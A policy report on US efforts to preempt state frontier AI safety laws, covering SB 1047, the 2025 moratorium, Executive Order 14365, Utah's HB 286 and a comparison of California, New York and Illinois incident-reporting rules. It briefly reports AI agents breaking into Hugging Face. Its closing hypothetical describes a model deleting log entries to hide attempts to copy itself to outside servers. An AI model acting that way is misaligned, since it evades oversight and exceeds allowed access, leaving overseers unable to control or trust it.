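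SB 1047 inspired a narrower proposal. On 17 June 2024, while the bill was in the California Assembly, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that Congress should preempt mainly state rules on AI models, such as SB 1047, rather than rules on particular uses of AI or on people's conduct. States could still decide, for example, whether employers might use AI to screen job applicants. Ball and Rozenshtein objected mainly that California could set the country's tolerance for AI risk, although most Americans have no vote there.

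They also answered the argument that states must act because Congress hasn't, suggesting that federal inaction might be "a deliberate choice". Senators had heard the case for regulating models at Schumer's forums and had then published a roadmap that gave it low priority. If the inaction was deliberate, California would be overriding a national decision. But the roadmap asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, which suggests that senators were putting off the decision.

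Ball and Rozenshtein suggested three ways to write the law:

- Congress could bar state laws that hinder the distribution of models whose weights anyone can download.
- It could reserve technical standards for federal agencies such as NIST.
- It could limit state liability rules by presuming that the user of a model, and not its developer, is responsible for misuse.

The presumption about users reappeared in a draft federal bill by Ball, Brian Chau and Van Linberg. Chau announced it on his blog, From the New World, where he wrote that laws like SB 1047 should be illegal, "at least at the State level". Under the draft, someone harmed by a fraud committed with an AI model could hold the fraudster responsible. The developer might share the blame only if the user could show that the model had failed. States would have kept their own rules on fraud, deepfakes and AI in medicine. Chau said this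 limit was tactical, because existing industries preferred the current rules on how they used AI and would fight a broader bill.

The draft probably appeared after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, though its exact date is uncertain. The *Policy Brief* from Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposed SB 1047, describes what seems to be the same bill under the name BALANCE AI Act. The group's research page lists the brief above its notice of the veto, and the page appears to run from newest to oldest. If that order is right, the draft was meant to stop later bills like SB 1047, since Newsom had already stopped that one.

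Others called for preemption while SB 1047 was still on Newsom's desk. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, writing in The Washington Times (2024) on 21 September, cited the California bill and an Illinois law on AI in hiring. His model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped new taxes on internet access for three years and later became permanent through an act of Congress. He argued that Congress could claim exclusive authority over AI development and then choose not to regulate it. His proposal was closer to the 2025 moratorium than Ball's were, because it would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules.

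Members of Congress also took sides on SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, welcomed the veto and said the issue "should be handled at the federal level" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, also opposed the bill, and a few months later he became one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House.

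Several other opponents of SB 1047 followed the same path. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* records that R Street signed a letter asking Newsom for a veto. R Street's fellow Thierer went on to promote the moratorium. In May 2025, Alliance for the Future (2025) urged the Senate to keep the House's version. Ball went to work in the Trump administration. The first claim is therefore sound if it also allows for Colorado's influence. It doesn't settle the second, because someone who dislikes AI regulation in general would have opposed SB 1047 and supported the moratorium even if the two were unrelated.

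### What companies asked the White House for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited public comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied against the moratorium, told Obsolete that this was when preemption gained its real momentum. Companies and their trade groups made these requests in March:

| Respondent | Request about state AI laws |
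|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a "purely voluntary" national framework |
| Google | Preemption, with a national framework for frontier models centred on national security |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A federal law that preempts state restrictions on developing models |
| TechNet | A moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, until national standards exist |
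| Amazon | No explicit request, but a complaint about a growing patchwork |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | No mention of preemption |

TechNet's request is the best documentary evidence that frontier bills helped to cause the moratorium. Two months before the House voted, the trade association, whose members included OpenAI, Google and Meta, asked for a moratorium by name and said its aim was to stop frontier bills. Google and Andreessen Horowitz also wrote specifically about AI models. A company worried mainly about Colorado's law on discrimination would have had little reason to phrase its request that way.

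However, the House went much further than TechNet had asked. The moratorium TechNet proposed would have covered only frontier development and ended once there were national standards. TechNet did not speak for all its members, either. Anthropic was also a member, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the House's moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

### How the moratorium entered the budget bill

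The House already had a less drastic plan. In December 2024 a bipartisan AI task force, co-chaired by Obernolte, had set out several options for preemption, including federal minimum and maximum standards. Obernolte preferred to go "issue by issue", according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors ‘issue by issue’ approach to AI regulation* (2025). In February he told a technology conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

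Meanwhile, the House Energy and Commerce Committee was working on a federal privacy law. Its request for comments included a section on state AI laws, and Thierer responded on 3 April with his case for a moratorium. He wrote that "at a minimum" a moratorium should stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models, citing SB 1047 as an example. He also wanted Congress to consider blocking discrimination laws like Colorado's. He noted that state and federal legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024.

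By 9 May the count of AI bills had reached 1,000, the figure that Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Thierer used in the title of *1,000 AI Bills* (2025). They opened with a frontier bill, New York's RAISE Act, which then still required yearly audits. They warned that if several states passed similar bills, a laboratory might need a different auditor in each state, working to different standards. They saw particular harm in bills that regulated models, such as SB 1047, and in bills that tried to prevent discrimination, such as Colorado's.

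That month the committee put a moratorium into the Republicans' budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. As R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains, states, cities and counties could not have enforced any law specifically targeting AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after the bill's enactment. The last category could include software very different from a frontier model, such as programs that rank job applicants or recommend rents. The text had a few exemptions, and states could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud, to people who used AI.

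The moratorium applied to much more than frontier AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that it would probably preempt more than 200 existing state laws. No state had enacted a frontier law by May 2025, so the moratorium would immediately have stopped only laws on other subjects. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, cited rules on sexually explicit AI images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting software and telephone scams as examples.

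The House passed the budget bill by a single vote. That vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium, because the bill also contained the main items of President Trump's programme. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said in June that she would oppose it if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium intact.

### The Senate version and the broadband money

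Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation, instead of the usual 60 votes. But under the Byrd Rule, senators can remove provisions that don't sufficiently affect the federal budget. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions can stay. A ban on state AI laws looked clearly unable to pass this test.

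Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on spending. His version offered states $500 million in new grants for expanding internet access but required any state that took the money to suspend its AI laws. The parliamentarian accepted this, to widespread surprise. Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide, said he had "never seen that before". A few days later the parliamentarian reopened the question, and Cruz had to clarify that a state would put its older broadband grants at risk only if it accepted some of the new money.

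The older grants totalled $42.5 billion, 85 times as much as the new ones. If the government divided both sums among the states in the same proportions, a state that accepted $10 million in new money would put $850 million at risk. Obsolete reported that Cruz's fact sheet did not mention the larger sum, and neither did the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, in a reply to sceptical governors. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, also complained that vague drafting made it broader than Cruz's team publicly claimed.

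This version was poorly designed for stopping frontier bills. Montana and New York were due similar amounts of broadband money, equal to 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's. New York could have refused the new grants and kept the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June while the Senate was debating the moratorium. California could have refused them too. The pressure would have been strongest on poor, rural states, which were less likely to regulate AI anyway.

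At the end of June the sponsors shortened the moratorium to five years, apparently to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. They also added exemptions for laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. These laws would still have had to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the Institute for Law & AI thought the exemptions would fail to protect the laws the sponsors meant to save. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, after Republicans who distrusted large technology companies or defended states' rights joined Democrats in opposing it.

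### Obernolte's account

Obernolte later said he never meant the moratorium to become law in that form. According to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he called it "a messaging amendment" and said its supporters had not expected it to get out of committee. He was "flabbergasted when it got off the floor of the House" and not at all surprised when the Senate removed it. He wanted to establish that the federal government should "go first", decide which parts of AI regulation belong to interstate commerce, and leave the rest to the states.

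Other people involved also thought the moratorium had gone further than anyone planned. A political consultant who advised its opponents told Obsolete that it was a tactic that succeeded unexpectedly, and a technology lobbyist who opposed it called it a "fluke". Obernolte's account is also consistent with his statement to NOTUS in May 2025 that he hoped Congress would pass comprehensive AI legislation in "months, not years" (*House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI*).

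A ten-year ban on state rules was an odd way to prepare for a federal law only months away. Once companies were safe from state rules, they would have had much less reason to accept federal ones, so the ban might well have delayed the law Obernolte wanted. Even if he was only sending a message, Cruz worked to pass the ban, redesigning the provision to satisfy the Byrd Rule and negotiating over its details until the last days of June.

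Obernolte's explanation was about the order in which the federal government and the states should act, and he did not single out frontier bills. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025) reported that he had warned in February 2025 that AI could repeat the "patchwork" of state privacy laws. His opposition to SB 1047 may have influenced him, but he did not present the moratorium as a response to the bill.

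### Did frontier bills cause the moratorium?

Obsolete calls SB 1047 "likely a major inspiration" for the push, but this is the writer's inference, and no public drafting record confirms it. The consultant came closest to describing a cause, saying that technology companies already facing AI bills in several states started the effort in the hope of making legislators elsewhere doubt that their own bills would survive. The consultant did not say which bills the companies had in mind.

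The lobbyist instead said that the moratorium came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the largest companies also wanted it but thought it too greedy to request. If so, the connection with SB 1047 is stronger, because Andreessen Horowitz was one of that bill's loudest opponents and its submission to the White House asked for relief from state rules on developing models. Both sources were anonymous and on the same side of the fight, so neither account is firm evidence.

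Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican whose committee wrote the moratorium, said in March 2025 that America must not "regulate like Europe or California regulates". He could have meant SB 1047, the more than 30 AI bills then pending in California, or the state's approach to regulation in general.

The moratorium's breadth is the main evidence that frontier bills did not play a large role in provoking the preemption push. Ball and his co-authors had already shown how a bill could preempt state laws on AI models while leaving hiring and deepfakes to the states, and TechNet had proposed a moratorium with similar limits. The House committee chose to cover automated decision systems as well, which makes sense if its members were at least as worried about laws like Colorado's as about frontier bills.

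But a broad ban was also easier to write. Thierer had recommended a moratorium partly because deciding what to preempt was "legally challenging and politically contentious". A drafter who cared only about frontier bills might still have written a broad ban to avoid that argument, especially if nobody expected the text to pass. So the ban's breadth makes it less likely that frontier bills were the main cause, but doesn't rule that out.

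Frontier bills were probably one of several causes of the moratorium. Companies named them in their requests, and the man who proposed the moratorium put them first among the laws it should stop. No public evidence shows that they mattered more to the House committee than discrimination laws or the total number of state bills.

### The return in the defence bill

When Congress returned to the subject, California was about to enact a frontier law, SB 53. On 18 September 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork of indecision’ from state AI laws* (2025) began its coverage of the hearing with the bill, which was then awaiting Newsom's decision. Thierer told the subcommittee that Congress should first preempt state rules on frontier laboratories and models, and then state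 requirements for audits and impact assessments aimed at discrimination. He said states could keep control of AI in policing, schools and elections.

The hearing came more than two months after the Senate vote, so it cannot help explain the first moratorium. But it shows that frontier bills had become a leading argument for the next attempt. Newsom signed SB 53 eleven days after the hearing.

In November House leaders proposed adding a freeze on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. Because it passes so reliably, members often try to attach unrelated measures to it. According to Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law* (2025), the proposal covered laws on automated decisions as well as AI, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which has no role in frontier safety, opposed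 it. President Trump backed the wider campaign by demanding "one Federal Standard", quoted in Jung (2026), a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation.

While the attempt was under way, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that no moratorium had a realistic chance unless its supporters paired it with some substantive federal policy. Congressional leaders left the moratorium out of the final bill. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, later said that Congress had "twice overwhelmingly rejected" preemption, although only the first attempt ended in a 99 to 1 vote. Trump turned to an executive order in December.

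SB 53 may have made this second attempt more urgent, since companies now faced an enacted frontier law. But supporters of preemption had lost in July and would have had reason to try again even if Newsom had vetoed the bill. They also proposed, as before, to block far more than frontier laws.

### Would there have been a push without frontier bills?

Most of the 1,000 bills that Frazier and Thierer counted would have existed even if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047 and no other state had written a frontier bill. They named measures similar to California's in only three other states, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, though they did not say how many of the 1,000 bills concerned frontier models. Even if 20 did, that would leave 980 others. In September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found only "a few states" debating rules for AI developers, mostly on transparency. Colorado was the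 only state with a sweeping law.

Frazier and Thierer praised some of the bills they counted, such as those to study how government agencies use AI. The discrimination bills concerned business more. Dozens of states had considered them, and a working group with legislators from more than 45 states was trying to coordinate them. Polis's request to Congress shows that one of these laws could prompt a call for preemption even without SB 1047. He later also endorsed the idea of a moratorium.

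The argument that state laws create a patchwork is also older than frontier bills. Wiener recalled in 2024 that the industry had given similar warnings about California's privacy law in 2018, and that Congress still hadn't passed a national one six years later. Obernolte, by contrast, concluded from that history that Congress should act on AI before the states did. His colleagues on the Energy and Commerce Committee were already asking about state AI laws as part of their work on privacy. Preemption's supporters therefore already had an argument and a sympathetic committee, and could have used both against Colorado's law even if no state had proposed a frontier bill.

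Even the campaigners who had started with SB 1047 soon turned to other state AI bills. By May 2025, Alliance for the Future's *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI* was justifying the moratorium by citing the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures. Ball's later federal proposal, published in Hyperdimensional as *Be It Enacted*, would have blocked new state laws on AI developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, discrimination, mental health and disclosure. Only disclosure overlaps much with what frontier bills require.

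Frontier bills may still have mattered out of proportion to their number. They apply to some of the richest companies in the industry, which can afford to lobby for years. Without SB 1047, OpenAI and Google might have left the fight over Colorado's law to employers and software vendors. The Carnegie researchers doubted the need for universal preemption, but they thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development, because it is a national industry and involves national security. The preemption campaign would have lacked its most persuasive example, and perhaps some of its money, without frontier bills.

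Yet some of the same companies had broader complaints. In May 2025 Sam Altman told senators that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of regulation. State laws on chatbots, privacy or discrimination could also create that problem. If a safety group had stayed out of Sacramento to avoid provoking Congress, it would probably have faced a moratorium anyway, and the House's version would have blocked any state frontier bill the group proposed in the following ten years.

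## What has federal pressure done to bills in the states?

After Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill, the Trump administration tried to restrain the states without new legislation. Its formal measures had produced little by December 2026, and no court had ruled on a frontier AI law. Informal pressure had more effect, and frontier AI bills stalled or were narrowed in several states with Republican legislatures. Illinois still enacted one with independent audits.

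### The instruments of Executive Order 14365

President Trump's December 2025 order could not override state laws by itself, so it set tasks for federal agencies. Several of these tasks depended on a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). States with laws on the list would lose some of their federal broadband money, the "non-deployment funds" that don't pay for building networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would wait for the list before considering a national disclosure standard.

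The Justice Department's task force could sue without waiting for the list. Agencies also had to consider whether to make a state with a conflicting AI law promise not to enforce it while it received their other discretionary grants.

| Instrument | Deadline | Known result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; joined a suit against Colorado's discrimination law |
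| Commerce Department list | 11 March 2026 | None |
| Notice on broadband funds | 11 March 2026 | None |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the list | None |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, not final |

*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, and that Commerce had published neither the list nor the broadband notice by 22 June. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws and mentioned no Commerce list. It still treated a first court ruling on the task force's arguments as something to watch for.

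These delays matter for frontier laws, which work mainly through disclosure. Commerce's list had to include laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and the FCC's standard would have dealt with disclosure directly. Of the three agencies, only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) produced anything, and its task had the least to do with frontier AI.

The FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its proposed policy statement. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the commission would treat a company as deceptive if it steered a model's answers towards an undisclosed aim instead of what users asked for or reasonably expected. Under the FTC's theory, if a company adjusts a hiring model to comply with Colorado's discrimination law and the adjustment deceives the employers who use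 the model, federal law forbids what the Colorado law requires and therefore preempts that law.

The theory has an obvious weakness, because a company that tells its customers about the adjustment has hardly deceived them. It also has little bearing on a law like SB 53, which does not prescribe what a company's models should answer. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the text as guidance, not a rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state laws. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that even some supporters of preemption doubted the proposal would work.

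The threat to withhold federal broadband money had some effect even without a formal notice. In Missouri, an AI liability bill met resistance because the state might lose $900 million of that money, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Bullock had expected the funding provision to work this way.

### Utah's HB 286

The White House's best-known intervention used none of these instruments. Its target was a frontier bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had once worked in sales at Google. The bill, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, much like California's. A developer above both would have had to:

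- publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments before deploying a new frontier model
- publish and follow a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users
- report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, or to the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours if a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury
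- send the office a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months

The state could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Employees whose companies punished them for reporting a danger could have sued for reinstatement and double their lost pay.

HB 286 had stricter rules than SB 53 on reporting incidents. Developers would have had to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, and a harmless loss of control if it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The bill would have taken effect on 6 May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in showed such an increase in risk, but the lack of injuries would not have exempted it from reporting.

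Fiefia presented the bill largely as a child safety measure and told legislators about a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A House committee approved it 8 to 0 on 27 January, according to the bill-tracking service PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). When it reached the House floor on 5 February, members "circled" it, or set it aside without a vote. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, made the motion.

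A week later the White House sent the leader of Utah's Senate Republicans a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It declared the administration "categorically opposed" to the bill and called the bill "unfixable", but gave no legal argument and suggested no amendment.

According to Utah Public Radio, the memo came before the House decided to set the bill aside, but PRIA's record shows the reverse order. The memo therefore can't have caused that decision, though earlier pressure might have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, which would mean they began around the start of the month, before the bill reached the floor. Axios's source said a White House official had told Fiefia that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

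The child safety exemption in Executive Order 14365 only limits which state laws the White House may ask Congress to preempt. It does not stop officials from suing a state or lobbying its legislators, though some news coverage suggested that it should have protected a bill like Fiefia's.

The administration's reasons for opposing Utah's HB 286 remained vague. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said that the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand federal concern about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, 2026). The bill did not tell the federal government what to do on national security. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic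 risk and let companies redact published documents to protect national security. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said that regulation should be left to the states, but the House had not voted on the bill, so he could not sign it.

The bill died when the session ended on 6 March. Some later accounts, including Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), say it died in the Senate, but BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that it never left the House. The mistake probably comes from confusion with HB 438, a separate Fiefia bill on companion chatbots. The Senate rejected HB 438 by 15 votes to 12 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

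### Fiefia's primary and the bill's return

In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 7,038 votes to 3,088, with 69.5% of the vote (State of Utah, *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass*, 2026). He had criticised AI companies' election spending during the campaign, and said afterwards that he would continue his AI work in the Senate (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

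The result suggests that a Republican could defy the White House on AI without losing his party's voters, but it does not show that they were voting for frontier regulation. Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) reported that McCay blamed his loss on high prices and his own bill to subsidise professional hockey, while a political consultant pointed to his attempt to change the state flag. Fiefia said voters had talked to him most about affordability, growth and protecting children online. Two other prominent Republican incumbents lost the same night, including the Senate president, Stuart Adams, who had helped to approve an unpopular data centre.

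Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the session that starts in January 2027 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He may find more support in the state government this time. In September the head of Utah's AI office told legislators that they could consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities (KSL, *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?*). Fiefia will be in the Senate, but the bill will still have to pass the House, where it stalled before.

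It isn't clear how much of the frontier half will return. At the event Keith covered, Fiefia argued that states should keep authority over matters like children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handled catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division would leave Washington most of what the public safety plan covered.

### From Tennessee to Illinois

In Tennessee, Republican Senator Ken Yager promoted a bill on large frontier models and companion chatbots at a hearing on 24 March. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the rules for frontier models. MultiState attributes the change to White House intervention and says federal officials were trying to block California-style safety requirements while letting chatbot protections for children proceed.

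MultiState also lists Nebraska and Florida among the states where frontier bills stalled or changed after federal pressure. There is little public evidence about what happened in Nebraska. The state did enact restrictions on chatbots in 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026).

The best-documented dispute in Florida was about other AI rules. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted an AI "Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over children's use of companion chatbots and make companies tell customers when they were talking to a machine. The state House refused to advance it. Its Republican speaker, Daniel Perez, said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. DeSantis replied that the federal government wasn't acting.

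Illinois passed SB 315 in May with almost no opposition in either chamber. When the Associated Press asked its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, about Trump's threats, she said of her state, "we're pretty independent". Illinois Republicans also voted for the bill, so being in Trump's party was not enough to turn legislators against frontier regulation.

Results differed between states because of who could stop a bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that the people who occupy "a choke point in politics" become intimidated (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026). In Utah and Florida, Republican leaders decided which bills received a vote, so the White House only needed to influence a few people. In Illinois, Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, and had less reason to fear displeasing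 the president. New York's Democratic governor had likewise signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening an enacted AI law under federal pressure, though its 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination rather than frontier AI. The act was the only state law that Trump's order mentioned.

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado in federal court over the law on 9 April 2026. According to Jung, the Justice Department joined xAI's side two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung counts this as the task force's first victory, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had decided whether the law was valid.

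The new law mainly requires businesses to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC's complaint that the law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuit was one cause, but Levy reports that Colorado also watered down the law amid pressure from Polis, who had asked Congress to override such laws when he signed the original in 2024. Federal pressure probably helped him get a change he already wanted, and may have made it happen sooner.

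The Justice Department would find it harder to repeat this against a frontier law. It relied on a private company to sue Colorado, and Jung expects it to have more difficulty in cases it brings alone. A frontier developer would be the natural plaintiff against SB 53, but OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen that law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's law.

### Would the bills have failed anyway?

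HB 286 might have failed even without pressure from the White House. Most bills fail in any legislature, and senators rejected Fiefia's chatbot bill, HB 438, after it had passed the House by 68 votes to 1. HB 438 dealt with children's safety, which the White House had said it would not target, and one of its sponsors was the Senate leader who received the memo against HB 286. HB 286 would have placed broader duties on the richest AI companies.

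Many Republican legislators also prefer narrower AI laws. Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the AI law that Texas passed in 2025, told Bloomberg Government that legislators disagreed about whether to regulate "what AI could theoretically do" or specific things that nobody wanted it to do. He preferred the second approach, which leaves little room for frontier bills because they mostly concern disasters that haven't happened. Perez may also have had his own reasons for blocking the governor's bills and found Trump's position a convenient explanation.

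However, states remained interested in regulating AI after Trump's order. Levy reports that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. In March a group of state lawmakers also asked the White House to stop blocking state AI laws, "including those advanced by Republican legislatures" (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *State Lawmaker Letter Let States Legislate on AI* (2026)).

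The evidence that pressure changed the outcome is strongest in Tennessee, where the bill's author dropped its frontier rules within two weeks of promoting it. In Utah, pressure probably kept HB 286 from getting a House vote, since the speaker acknowledged the administration's objections. The bill could have won that vote, as nobody had voted against it in committee, but it is much less certain that the Senate would have passed it. The evidence from Florida is mostly about other kinds of AI rules, and too little is known about Nebraska to choose between the explanations.

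## Do state frontier laws create a patchwork?

Trade associations and the White House justify overriding state AI laws mainly by warning of a patchwork, in which a company must obey different rules in different states. The three frontier laws fit this description only partly. A large developer must send much the same information to several offices by different deadlines, but it can obey all three laws at once, and they cover almost no small firms. The warning is more convincing about the future, because no state has to match its law to the others, and Illinois has already gone further by requiring audits.

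### The objection

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, and its allies told Congress in the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) that "growing regulatory fragmentation" threatened national security and economic competitiveness. Part of the complaint is that if two states define a frontier developer differently, a company may have duties in one and none in the other. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), raised this worry about AI products in general at the December 2026 event that Keith covered. A company might also have to report one incident to several states on different forms, and officials might disagree about whether it had to report the incident at all.

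One state can also end up setting the rule for the whole country, because a developer will probably write a single safety framework that satisfies the strictest state. A company that can comply with three state laws might not be able to comply with thirty, especially if legislatures keep amending them.

The risk is greatest for small firms, because they need roughly the same legal advice as large companies but have far less money to pay for it. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that differing state laws disproportionately harm small businesses. Schruers thought some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. Even opponents of the 2025 moratorium accepted part of this argument. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) granted that preemption would help prevent fragmentation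 and spare start-ups high compliance costs.

### The three laws compared

In July 2026, lawyers gave their clients opposite descriptions of Illinois's law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that it added to an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine emphasised that California, New York and Illinois used "the same core regulatory template". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's public act give some support to both descriptions.

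| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Same | Same |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risks | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
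| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, and the Department of Financial Services for registration | Attorney General, and the state emergency agency for registration |

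California's and New York's laws use almost the same wording to define who must comply and what counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. The clearest mismatch in definitions is within California's law, whose whistleblower section defines an incident more broadly than its reporting section does. The two states' laws differ much more on deadlines and audits. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley called New York's law "another unique state standard", citing its 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's.

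### An incident in early 2027

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue sells a frontier model nationwide. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers discover that the model, while doing routine coding work for the company, has deleted entries from its activity logs to hide attempts to copy itself to outside servers. Nobody was testing it for deception. The company decides the same morning that this behaviour materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, so the incident falls under the deception clause in all three laws.

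| Deadline | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | A suitable police or public safety agency, but only if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | The new AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Illinois's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and separately the state's Attorney General |
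| Tuesday 16 February | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The states ask for the same information: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The company could write one report by Thursday morning and send it to all four offices. California allows twelve more days, but the company has little reason to wait. All three laws let it file an amended report if it learns more.

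Deciding whether an incident qualifies is harder. California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, and New York's office could interpret the same wording differently. The reporting deadlines also start running at different times. California's starts when the company discovers the incident, while those in New York and Illinois can start once the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. A company that strongly suspects its model of deception but is still investigating may therefore have to tell New York and Illinois before California.

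By February 2027 California's law will have applied for a year and New York's for a month. Illinois's rules on incidents, registration, reports on new models and whistleblowers will also be in force, but its framework duty will not. If the investigation shows that the company broke its own framework, California and New York could each seek a penalty, but Illinois could not yet. Each of the three attorneys general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the reporting deadlines, a combined maximum of $3 million, or 0.15% of this company's revenue.

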